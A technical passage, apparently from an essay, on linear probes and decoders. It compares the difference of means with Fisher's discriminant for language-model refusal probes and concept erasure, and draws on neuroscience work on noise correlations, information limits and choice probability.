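| 0.9 | (1.1, −0.8) | 7.37 | 8.7% | 2.91 | 19.7% |

When the features are uncorrelated, δ is the best readout. At ρ = 0.6, reading out along δ is worse than using the first feature alone, which has D = 4 and an error rate of 15.9%. At ρ = 0.9, reading out along δ produces more than twice as many errors as the best readout.

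The second feature, alarming words, gets a negative weight at ρ = 0.6 even though it is higher on harmful requests. Within a class, a request that is one unit higher on harmfulness is on average 0.6 units higher on alarming words. Harmful requests are two units higher on harmfulness, so this alone would make them 1.2 units higher on alarming words, but they are only 1 unit higher. Among requests with the same harmfulness value, the harmful ones therefore tend to have slightly fewer alarming words.

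The effect is easier to see at ρ = 0.9. Suppose a request has a harmfulness value of 1, halfway between the class averages. The probability that it is harmful is 89% if its alarming-words value is 0 but 11% if that value is 1, because in the second case the alarming words account for the raised harmfulness value.

We can also write D = 4 + (1 − 2ρ)² / (1 − ρ²), where 4 is what the first feature contributes and the rest is what the second one adds. At ρ = 0.5 the second feature adds nothing and gets no weight, although its average differs between the classes by a full standard deviation. Above 0.5, stronger correlation helps, because the second feature becomes a better measure of variation that the classifier can subtract from the first. (No weights can subtract variation that lies along δ itself, which neuroscientists call information-limiting.)

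### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain responded. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns. A filter contains the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, which a brain-computer interface needs to do accurately. A pattern contains the amounts by which the signal changes each measurement, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding where to cut.

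In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel.

In a second example, two classes differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Fisher's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class difference gets twice the weight of the other. Including this second channel raises the separability from 8.8 to 21.4 and lowers the error rate from 6.9% to 1.0%.

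Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. For Fisher's discriminant, Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.6, Σ times (1.4, −0.2) is (1.28, 0.64), which is 0.64 times (2, 1). Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of both classes' data combined. By the law of total covariance, this adds a multiple of δδᵀ to Σ, so the product gets longer but still points along δ.

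*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the filters (probe weights) and patterns of 150 language-model probes across 25 tasks. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 (73°) for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 (77°) for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable. Each probe had five versions, each trained on a different part of the data, and the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights, compared with 0.99 for both the patterns and the differences of means.

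The patterns also had a median cosine of 0.99 with δ, but this is nearly guaranteed. On its training data, a well-fitted probe's score closely matches the class label, and the covariance between the activations and the label is exactly proportional to δ. Anyone with the labels can therefore compute δ directly, without the conversion.

A probe's weights are thus a poor guide to which features differ between classes. A sparse autoencoder feature with a large negative weight in a refusal probe may be more active on refused requests than on others, less active, or equally active. If several features have nonzero weights, we can conclude only that at least one of them contains the signal, according to Haufe and colleagues. The weights can also be a poor choice for steering, since adding (1.1, −0.8) to an activation would lower the second feature, while harmful requests raise it.

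Converting weights to a pattern doesn't make the result causal, either. It gives back δ, with all its confounds.

### The angle between the two directions

δ and Σ⁻¹δ are parallel when Σ is spherical, meaning that activations vary equally in every direction with no correlations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this condition. It is sufficient but stronger than necessary. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove that the two are parallel exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that multiplying δ by Σ changes only its length.

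They also bound the angle in all other cases. Let κ be the condition number of Σ, the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. Then

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 1/κ

In the two-feature example, ρ = 0.6 gives κ = 4 and a lower bound of 0.25, while the actual cosine is 0.82. At ρ = 0.9, κ is 19, the bound is 0.05 and the cosine is 0.46. A classical inequality gives a tighter bound of 2√κ/(1 + κ). This is 0.80 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

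The bound guarantees that the directions never point more than 90° apart, but it barely narrows the angle further for real activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the end of a prompt occupy few effective dimensions, so their variance differs enormously between directions. With κ = 10,000, even the tighter version of the bound allows a cosine as low as 0.02, so the angle has to be measured.

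### Covariance-corrected truth probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on LLaMA-2 models to separate true statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", from false ones. They wanted to find the direction along which the model represents truth, and they worried that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, would miss it. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference, which is another case of the filter effect.

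Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, uses δ as its weights. For new statements from the same dataset as the training data, they used Σ⁻¹δ instead. They interpret this as taking the difference of means after whitening, a linear transformation that makes the activations uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction. They also proved that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data and Gaussian classes with equal covariance. When the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than coordinates, logistic regression tends instead toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

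For statements from other datasets, Marks and Tegmark used δ without the correction. The two-feature example shows why the correction is risky there. The weights (1.1, −0.8) have an error rate of 8.7% when the correlation is 0.9, but 30% on data with the same averages and no correlation, compared with 13.2% for δ. The correction subtracts variation that the two features share, and if they don't share any, it subtracts useful signal and adds noise.

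### Erasing a concept

Some researchers want to remove a concept from activations so that no linear probe can detect it, for instance to stop a classifier from using gender or to see how a model behaves without the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. With two classes, this means δ = 0.

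One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all the class averages are the same, the classifier therefore can't achieve a lower average loss than the best classifier that gives the same output for every input.

Many edits make δ zero. The one that Belrose and colleagues derived, called LEACE, changes the activations least in mean square. For two classes their formula simplifies to

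x′ = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the average over all the data. The edit measures the concept with Fisher's filter and then subtracts it along the pattern. An orthogonal projection, the more common way to remove a direction, uses δ for both steps. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are already white. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9, with equally common classes, LEACE changes activations by a mean square of 1.93 and the orthogonal projection by 2.97. Both remove δ completely.

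This difference can change a scientific conclusion. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. On LLaMA 7B, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model does rely on this information. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 that comes from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. Used alone, it would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. (It also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the correlations may not explain the whole gap.)

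LEACE removes only what linear classifiers can detect, so it would not change the model neuron from Yang and colleagues, which encodes edge orientation only in its variance.

An edit can also damage other concepts. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to protect a chosen one. Their method, SPLICE, can remove gender, for example, while leaving the covariance between the activations and a person's profession unchanged. They also prove that if a researcher retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularization, every edit that removes the same direction leads to the same predictions. The choice of edit matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as when someone edits activations partway through a language model.

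Overlap between directions limits any such edit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out the geometry for two directions with cosine c. Removing one by orthogonal projection keeps only 1 − c² of the other's squared length. An oblique projection can preserve the other completely, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²). For a cosine of 0.75, typical of the knowledge and safety refusal directions that Son and colleagues estimated, the orthogonal projection keeps 44% of the squared length, and the oblique one stretches some activations by a factor of about 1.5.

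### More coordinates than prompts

These formulas all use the inverse of Σ, and researchers rarely have enough prompts to estimate it. Suppose a researcher has 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. After the researcher subtracts each class's average from its activations, the 256 results span at most 254 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 3,842 or more dimensions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. Fisher's ratio is infinite along any zero-variance direction where the class averages differ. Such a direction separates the training prompts perfectly but may not separate new ones.

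Having more prompts than coordinates does not fully solve the problem. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates are independent with variance 1, and the researcher collects 8,192 activations. A standard result in random matrix theory implies that the estimated variances along different directions will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the estimate of Σ then weights some directions nearly twelve times too heavily.

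These errors matter because D depends heavily on directions with little variance. At ρ = 0.9, the variance along (1, −1), the direction of the difference between the two features, is only 0.1. That direction accounts for a tenth of δ's squared length but contributes 5 of the 7.37 units of D. Estimating its variance as 0.05 would double its apparent contribution.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it:

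w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Along each principal direction of Σ, this divides δ's component by the variance plus λ, so a variance that the researcher underestimates can no longer produce an enormous weight. As λ grows, Σ matters less, and in the limit the direction is δ. The result for the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9 is:

| λ | Readout, up to scale | J(w) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1.1, −0.8) | 7.37 |
| 0.1 | (1.3, −0.7) | 6.66 |
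| 1 | (3.1, 0.2) | 3.80 |
| 10 | (21.1, 9.2) | 3.00 |
| very large | (2, 1) | 2.91 |

Shrinkage hurts in this table only because the table uses the true Σ. With an estimated Σ, some shrinkage usually helps, and you can choose the amount using held-out prompts. The sign of the second weight depends on λ, which is another reason not to interpret it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied λ on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built readouts for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, and tested them on held-out answers and reviews. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the scale of activations varies greatly between models. τ is about 0.01 in the LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

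The best readouts had λ close to τ in all six combinations of model and concept. Their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. If the scores are Gaussian, AUROC equals Φ(√(J/2)), so the separability J is about 6 to 8 for the best readouts and about 0.1 to 3 for δ. The gain is at least as large as in the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9. For truthfulness, the training and test answers came from the same benchmark, which favored a covariance correction.

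The least-shrunk readouts approximated Fisher's discriminant poorly. Sadeghi and Becker show that when there are fewer examples than coordinates, reducing λ toward zero leaves only the part of δ that lies outside the directions in which the training activations vary. The readout in this limit does not depend on how much the activations vary along those directions.

### Which covariance to use

A researcher can estimate Σ by pooling the covariances of the two classes, using one class alone, or using unrelated text, and this choice can change the direction of the readout. Failing to subtract the class averages is harmless because it adds a multiple of δδᵀ to Σ, which changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction, even after shrinkage with a fixed λ.

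Estimating the covariance from only one class can greatly change the readout. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.9 among harmful requests and 0 among harmless ones. The harmful covariance gives a readout direction of (1.1, −0.8), and the harmless one gives (2, 1). Pooling them gives a correlation of 0.45 and a direction of (1.55, 0.1), which gives the second feature almost no weight. The pooled covariance maximizes Fisher's ratio when the classes are equally common. But if the classes are Gaussian with different covariances, the optimal boundary is curved, so no single direction captures everything that separates them.

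General text offers far more data. Belrose and colleagues fit their part-of-speech erasure on about 4.2 million tokens, enough to estimate a covariance matrix well. Feucht points out that another line of work computes the covariance from the output embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, so that covariance doesn't depend on any text.

However, features may be correlated differently in general text than among the prompts a probe has to classify. If the two features were uncorrelated in general text but had a correlation of 0.9 within both classes of request, using the general covariance would give δ as the readout, with its error rate of 19.7%. Activations also spread over more dimensions inside a text than at the template token before the reply, so a covariance from ordinary text may fit poorly at that token, where many refusal probes operate.

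## What neuroscience found about correlated variability and decoding

Neuroscientists have long asked whether noise correlations make stimuli harder to tell apart. Their usual measure is the linear Fisher information,

I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

where f′ contains the change in each neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance over repeats of one exact stimulus. This is the separability D of Fisher's discriminant with f′ in place of δ. Its inverse, 1/I, is the error variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus.

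### The sign rule

Noise correlations usually reduce information when they have the same sign as signal correlations, and usually increase it when the signs are opposite. Suppose two neurons both fire more to stimulus 2 than to stimulus 1. If they also fluctuate together, a shared upward fluctuation during stimulus 1 looks like stimulus 2. If instead one tends to go up when the other goes down, their sum varies less and the stimuli are easier to tell apart.

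The two-feature example with δ = (2, 1) follows this rule. D is 5 when the features are uncorrelated within a class, 11.56 at a correlation of −0.6, and 4 at a correlation of 0.5.

Hu and colleagues proved the rule for any number of neurons. Let sᵢ be neuron i's slope divided by the standard deviation of its noise, and let ρᵢⱼ be the noise correlation between neurons i and j. For weak correlations,

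I ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ² − 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ ρᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The first sum is the information that independent neurons would carry. Each pair of neurons adds or subtracts information depending on whether its noise correlation and its signals agree in sign.

The rule holds for opposite-sign correlations of any strength, but for same-sign correlations it is certain to hold only when they are weak. Hu and colleagues show that I is a convex function of the correlations, so it never falls below its tangent, and the formula above is the tangent at zero correlation. If every pair has opposite signs, the tangent lies above the independent value, so I does too. If the signs agree, the tangent slopes downward, but the curve can bend back up, so stronger correlations may not do harm.

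In the two-feature example, D climbs back to 5 at a correlation of 0.8 and reaches 7.37 at 0.9. For two neurons with signals a and b of the same sign, the break-even correlation is

ρ* = 2ab / (a² + b²)

This threshold equals 1 when the two neurons' signals are equal, so positive correlation never helps such a pair. With signals of 5 and 1, it is only 0.38. As with the two features, the decoder uses the weaker neuron to subtract shared noise from the stronger one.

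### Strong correlations in the retina

Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, found a similar reversal using mutual information. This measures how much the responses reduce uncertainty about which of many stimuli appeared, whereas Fisher information concerns only neighboring stimuli. For a pair of neurons with fairly small correlations, they derived the change in information due to noise correlation:

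ΔI ≈ (α/2) ρₙ (ρₙ − βρₛ)

where ρₙ is the noise correlation, ρₛ is the signal correlation, and α and β are positive and at most 1. With β = 1 and a signal correlation of 0.3, a noise correlation of 0.1 reduces information and one of 0.4 increases it. β shrinks as neurons become more reliable, so reliable neurons need less noise correlation to benefit.

They tested this on a rat retina by repeatedly showing it three movies while recording from one type of output neuron. Nearby cells had positive noise correlations during all three movies, probably because of direct electrical connections between them, while the signal correlations depended on the movie. With a flickering checkerboard, noise correlations generally reduced information. With drifting gratings, they increased information in pairs with negative signal correlations and reduced it in pairs with positive ones. With moving disks, signal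 and noise correlations were both positive and similar in size, and the noise correlations increased information, contrary to the sign rule.

Raising the correlation while each neuron's noise stays fixed makes the joint response less variable, which could explain the gain. Mahuas and colleagues repeated the calculation with the joint variability held fixed. Strong correlations still helped, but the threshold rose to 2ρₛ/(1 + ρₛ²), or 0.55 for a signal correlation of 0.3.

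Most recordings from the brain nevertheless show the harmful pattern. Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* and attribute the pattern to the positive noise correlations that similarly tuned neurons usually have. Shared wiring is a likely cause of these correlations. Hofmann and Chacron (2018) explain in *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* that an input that carries a signal to two neurons also carries its own fluctuations to both.

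The pattern of correlations can differ even within one animal. For *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* (2021), Smith and Parker trained two monkeys to spot which of four dot patterns had changed in depth, and recorded from visual areas V1 and V4. Within each area, correlations over 20 to 30 milliseconds were stronger between neurons with similar depth preferences. Between the areas, correlations were slower, over 100 milliseconds or more, and were weaker between neurons with similar preferences. Combining signals from the two areas may therefore recover some of the information lost to correlations within each.

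### The same correlation with opposite effects

Early theory assumed identical neurons, and in that case even modest correlations are very costly. Suppose each of N neurons has a signal of one standard deviation and every pair has a noise correlation of c. Then

I = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, work through an example with a correlation of c = 0.1, a typical value for the cortex and retina. At that correlation, 100 neurons are equivalent to about 9 independent neurons, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 10. Adding more neurons barely helps because they all share the same fluctuation.

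Suppose instead that half of the neurons fire more as the stimulus increases and the other half fire less, while every pair keeps its noise correlation of 0.1. A decoder can subtract the falling half from the rising half, which cancels the shared fluctuation and adds the signals from the two halves. The information becomes N/(1 − c), which is 111 for 100 neurons and 1,111 for 1,000. Both populations have the same noise correlations, but information saturates almost immediately in the earlier one, while this one carries more than independent neurons would.

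### Information-limiting correlations

A decoder can cancel shared noise unless the noise has the same pattern across neurons as the signal. This is the central idea of the theory of information-limiting correlations, which dates from 2014. It divides the noise covariance into two parts:

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Information would grow without limit as neurons are added if Σ₀ were the only part. The other part has the pattern that would arise if the stimulus jittered between repeats with variance ε. A jitter of size j shifts the average response by j f′, just as a real change in the stimulus would.

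To find the effect on information, let I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′ be the information without jitter and let w = Σ₀⁻¹f′ be the best readout without it. Then

Σw = f′ + ε f′(f′ᵀw) = (1 + εI₀) f′

so Σ⁻¹f′ = w/(1 + εI₀), and therefore

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

With ε = 0.05, an I₀ of 100 becomes 16.7 and an I₀ of 1,000 becomes 19.6. In terms of error variances, the formula is 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. More neurons reduce 1/I₀ but not the jitter, so I can't exceed 1/ε = 20. The best readout direction is still w, so the decoder can't avoid the loss by choosing other weights.

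A jitter component this damaging can be too small to detect in pairwise correlations. Suppose each neuron has a noise variance of 1 and a slope of 0.1, and the neurons are otherwise independent, so I₀ = 0.01N. With 100,000 neurons, I₀ is 1,000. Jitter with ε = 0.05 gives each pair a covariance of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 and a correlation of almost the same size. An experimenter would need about four million repeats to reduce the standard error of one pair's correlation to 0.0005. But all five billion pairs share this correlation, so the variance along f′ rises from 1 to 51 and information falls from 1,000 to 19.6.

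If half the slopes are negative, half the pairs have a correlation of −0.0005 and the average over pairs is practically zero, but the loss of information is the same.

There is good reason to expect such a component in the brain. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and so inherits any noise in that input. Yang and colleagues add that the inherited noise passes through the same pathway as the signal, and that the brain cannot have more information than it receives. Noise at the eye that resembles a change in the stimulus will therefore still resemble one in the cortex.

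### The shuffle test

To measure the effect of noise correlations, experimenters compare real responses with shuffled ones. They take all the repeats of one stimulus and permute each neuron's responses independently, then do the same for every other stimulus. Each neuron keeps its average and variance for each stimulus, but responses from the same trial no longer go together, so the noise correlations disappear apart from chance. (Permuting across stimuli would destroy the signal as well.)

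Correlations raise two questions. The first is how much information they add or remove, which the experimenter measures by comparing the best decoder for real data with the best decoder for shuffled data. The second is how much a decoder loses by ignoring them. The experimenter measures this by training a "blind" decoder on shuffled data, testing it on real data, and comparing it with the best decoder for real data.

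The answers can be very different. The table gives the separability for four examples: the toy neurons A and B with their noise correlation of −0.6, the two features with δ = (2, 1) at each of two correlations, and 10,000 of the neurons with slope 0.1 and jitter ε = 0.05, for stimuli one unit apart.

| Example | Best decoder, real data | Best decoder, shuffled data | Blind decoder, real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
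| Neurons A and B | 50.5 | 20.8 | 46.6 |
| Two features, ρ = 0.6 | 4.06 | 5.00 | 3.38 |
| Two features, ρ = 0.9 | 7.37 | 5.00 | 2.91 |
| 10,000 neurons with jitter | 16.7 | 100 | 16.7 |

For neurons A and B, correlations more than double the separability, and a decoder that ignores them still gets most of the benefit. Correlations also help with the two features at ρ = 0.9, but a decoder that ignores them does worse than it would if there were none. Jitter removes five sixths of the information, but a decoder that ignores it does as well as one that models it, because the best weights are the same with or without jitter. A large shuffle effect is therefore no reason to think that a decoder must model correlations.

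Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, examined both questions in the same recordings. They placed 32-electrode arrays in two motion-sensitive areas of anesthetized marmosets and showed dots drifting left or right, 120 times per condition, at seven levels of coherence (the share of dots moving together). Decoders did better when the data were shuffled to remove the correlations, so the correlations reduced information. On the unshuffled data, decoders that learned the correlations generally outperformed those that ignored them. Correlations grew as coherence fell, but the same decoder worked at all coherences without a significant loss in performance.

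Koren and Panzeri (2026) note in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* that shuffled responses in the cortex often carry more information than real ones. They also describe mouse experiments in which the correlations that reduce information were stronger on trials where the animal chose correctly. In their explanation, a neuron that sums its inputs over a very short time responds better when the inputs arrive together, so correlation can help transmit information even while reducing how much there is. The shuffle test measures what an outside decoder could extract, but something else may limit the animal's own brain.

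### Does information saturate in large populations?

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues looked for the ceiling on information in mouse visual cortex. They showed four mice faint gratings drifting in eight directions and recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time over 16 sessions. They then added neurons to the analysis in random order and measured how much information the group carried for distinguishing two directions 45° apart. Each new neuron added less information than the one before, whereas in shuffled data information grew linearly.

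They fitted the curve

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where c is the information each neuron would add without limiting noise and I∞ is the ceiling. This is the jitter formula with I₀ = cN and ε = 1/I∞. It fitted better than unlimited linear growth in almost all comparisons. Setting I_N to 95% of the ceiling gives N = 19 I∞/c, which came to tens of thousands of neurons. The mouse's primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands, so the result would mean that its code is highly redundant. Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) also reported saturation in mouse visual cortex, using around a thousand neurons.

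Stringer and colleagues (2021) recorded far more neurons, 17,631 to 21,469 in each of five mice, while the animals passively viewed gratings oriented between 43° and 47°. They saw no clear saturation, even in their largest populations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) reanalyzed these recordings in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* and concluded that information would keep growing with more neurons.

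Their argument starts by splitting the information among the principal directions of the noise:

I = |f′|² Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the noise variance along direction i and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and f′. In a random sample of N neurons, |f′|² grows in proportion to N. Information can reach a ceiling only if the signal lies almost entirely along directions whose noise variance grows equally fast. Moosavi and colleagues found that the variance along the noisiest directions grows this fast and that these directions overlap with the signal, but enough of the signal lies along quieter directions that information doesn't reach a ceiling.

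In one mouse, the overlap cos²θᵢ grew as a power of λᵢ with exponent 1.42, while a ceiling on information would require an exponent above 1.86. The estimated information grows roughly as N to the power 0.52, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by about 1.4. All five mice fell on the no-ceiling side of the boundary, even after a correction for the limited number of trials. Correlations still make the code redundant, because doubling the number of independent neurons would double the information.

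Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies might have found a ceiling that doesn't exist. A saturating curve can fit unlimited growth very well over a limited range. Suppose the true information in N neurons is √N, and an experimenter measures it from 100 to 400 neurons, where it rises from 10 to 20. A curve of the form 1/I = a/N + b that passes through both endpoints stays within about 6% of the truth between them, but it predicts a ceiling of 30, while the true information reaches 100 at 10,000 neurons.

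Dropping the directions with little noise could also make the measured information saturate. Rumyantsev and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions before measuring information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, the measured information still saturated.

The question is still open. The newer analysis also extrapolates, since it assumes that power laws measured in up to about 20,000 neurons continue in larger populations, and Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that the information in the retina eventually sets a limit. One can also look for jitter by splitting the neurons into two halves and decoding the stimulus from each. Jitter causes the same error in both halves, so if their other errors are independent, the covariance between the two errors equals ε. On the narrow-range recordings of Stringer and colleagues, this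 method gives a jitter standard deviation of about 0.26°, which is very small but not zero.

The studies also tested different discriminations, such as between directions 45° apart at low contrast and between orientations a degree or two apart, and a ceiling for one need not apply to the other. A ceiling may also be too high to matter. Bartolo and colleagues (2020) recorded up to 800 neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a task with eye movements to the left or right. Decoders separated the two sides by about seven standard deviations, which would give an error rate of about 0.02% for bell-shaped distributions. More neurons could add information, but they could prevent very few additional errors.

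### Estimating information from few trials

All of these estimates need Σ⁻¹, and an experimenter who estimates Σ from a limited number of trials will usually overestimate the information. Suppose there are N neurons and T trials of each of two stimuli, and the responses are Gaussian with the same covariance. If the experimenter simply plugs the estimated averages and covariance into the formula for D, the expected result is

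(2T − 2)/(2T − N − 3) × (D + 2N/T)

The term 2N/T appears because chance differences between the two averages are counted as signal. The factor in front comes from inverting an estimated covariance, the same problem that shrinkage addresses in probes. With 100 neurons and a true D of 4, the expected estimate is 12.2 with 100 trials per stimulus and 4.4 with 1,000.

The experimenter can reverse this formula to correct the estimate if 2T is greater than N + 3. Kafashan and colleagues used bias-corrected estimates and repeated each direction at least as many times as there were neurons. Testing the decoder on new trials also avoids the inflation but tends to give too low a value, because weights learned from few trials are worse than the best ones.

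In many experiments with behaving animals, researchers can't collect that many trials. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, propose estimating only the part of the covariance that can be recovered from few trials. They simulated 100 neurons whose noise was concentrated in a few directions, as it often is in real recordings. With about 50 trials, the estimated direction of greatest noise had a cosine of about 0.9 with the true one. Individual covariances still couldn't be estimated reliably. For two neurons with a true covariance of 0.04, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.14 even with more than 100 trials.

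Heller and David's method projects every trial onto the plane defined by the main direction of shared noise and the difference between the two average responses. The experimenter then has to estimate only two variances and a covariance, instead of the 5,050 numbers in a full covariance matrix for 100 neurons. They also tried the method on recordings from ferret auditory cortex, with 50 repeats of each of 60 sounds.

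The plane always contains the average difference, which ordinary principal component analysis may discard if it has little variance. But a decoder confined to the plane cannot use the many less noisy directions outside it, so it can recover at most the true information, and possibly far less. The method is therefore suitable for comparing conditions within a small experiment, but not for deciding whether information saturates.

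### From neurons to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model, so applying their results to one is an inference from the mathematics and from how the models compute.

The argument about inherited noise should carry over. A model's activation at the end of a prompt depends only on the text, so, given what the model learned in training, it can't contain more information about what the user wants than the text does. A question about opening a locked car could come from its owner or from a thief. If activations move along δ according to how harmful a request appears, and some requests in each class are ambiguous, then activations within a class will spread along δ. Changing the weights or widening the model can't remove that part of the spread.

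The same formula applies with δ in place of f′. Suppose ambiguity moves activations along δ with a standard deviation of 0.3 times the distance between the two class averages. Then ε is 0.09 and D can't exceed 11.1. With Gaussian classes, even the best probe would be wrong on about 4.8% of requests.

Not all spread along δ is ambiguity, though. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9, the readout removes much of the spread by subtracting one feature from the other. The covariance alone doesn't determine how much of the spread is ambiguity, because for a fixed set of coordinates any Σ can be written as Σ₀ + ε δδᵀ for every ε from 0 up to 1/D. Neuroscientists try to identify the part that limits information by measuring how information grows as they add neurons. A researcher who has already recorded every coordinate of a layer can't add more and would have to change the input instead, for example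 by rewriting ambiguous requests so that the user's purpose is clear.

A neuron's response varies partly because of private noise, which is independent of other neurons' noise, so averaging over many neurons reduces its effect. This noise has no direct counterpart in a language model, whose activations at the end of a fixed prompt have no such variation. The only variation within a class of prompts is nuisance variation, which a probe's weights have to cancel.

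A researcher could shuffle each coordinate separately across the prompts in a class to measure how much the nuisance correlations help or hurt a linear probe, but the result would depend on the choice of axes. Neurons are natural units, whereas a feature can be any direction in activation space. If we describe the two features at ρ = 0.9 by their sum and difference instead, the new coordinates are uncorrelated within each class and shuffling changes nothing, although D is still 7.37. The sign rule can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same activations, depending on which directions a researcher calls features.

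Too few prompts cause the same problem as too few trials. With 4,096 coordinates, the correction for bias requires at least 2,050 prompts per class. With 2,500 per class and a true D of 4, the uncorrected estimate would average about 40. This bias doesn't depend on the shape of Σ, so it would be just as large if most of the variance lay in a few directions.

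## Activity that predicts a decision when the stimulus is fixed

A decoder fitted to recorded neurons measures what information they carry, but the animal may use only some of it. To find out what the animal uses, neuroscientists hold the stimulus fixed, since it influences both the neurons and the decision, and test whether the remaining variation in a neuron's response predicts what the animal will do. Such choice-related variation is easy to find but much harder to interpret.

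### Choice probability

Choice probability became the standard measure after a 1996 study of monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The experimenter takes all trials with one stimulus and sorts them by the animal's choice. A neuron's choice probability is the probability that a random response from trials where the choice matched the neuron's preferred stimulus is larger than a random response from trials where it didn't. This is the AUROC again, with the animal's two choices in place of two classes of prompt, and 0.5 is chance.

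Suppose a neuron that prefers upward motion fires 9, 12, 14 and 15 spikes on four trials when the monkey chooses "up", and 8, 10, 11 and 13 on four trials when it chooses "down". The "up" count is larger in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.75. Measured values are usually much closer to 0.5.

The stimulus has to stay the same because otherwise the measure would pick up the neuron's tuning. For example, a neuron might average 10 spikes for stimulus 1 and 16 for stimulus 2, in an animal that identifies both correctly 90% of the time. Even if the neuron's fluctuations had nothing to do with the decision, it would average 15.4 spikes when the animal reports stimulus 2 and 10.6 when it reports stimulus 1.

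The stimulus should also be ambiguous, since an easy one produces too few errors to compare with correct choices. An animal that is 95% correct makes only five errors in 100 trials. Experimenters therefore repeat a stimulus halfway between the two alternatives and reward the animal at random, because neither answer is right.

A related measure is easier to handle mathematically. Suppose the brain computes a continuous decision variable d and picks one option when d exceeds a threshold. A neuron's choice correlation, C, is the correlation between its response and d over repeats of one stimulus. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, show that for weak correlations

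choice probability ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) · h · C

where h depends only on how often the animal picks each option. It is 1 when the choices are evenly split and about 1.22 when they are split 90 to 10. A choice probability of 0.54 with evenly split choices therefore implies a choice correlation of about 0.09, so the neuron shares less than 1% of its variance with the decision variable.

### Why a neuron that the brain ignores can predict the choice

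If the brain reads neurons linearly, the decision variable is d = w·r, where r contains the neurons' responses and w the decoding weights. One might hope that neurons with large weights have large choice correlations. But the covariance between neuron k and d is

Cov(r_k, d) = (Σw)_k

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

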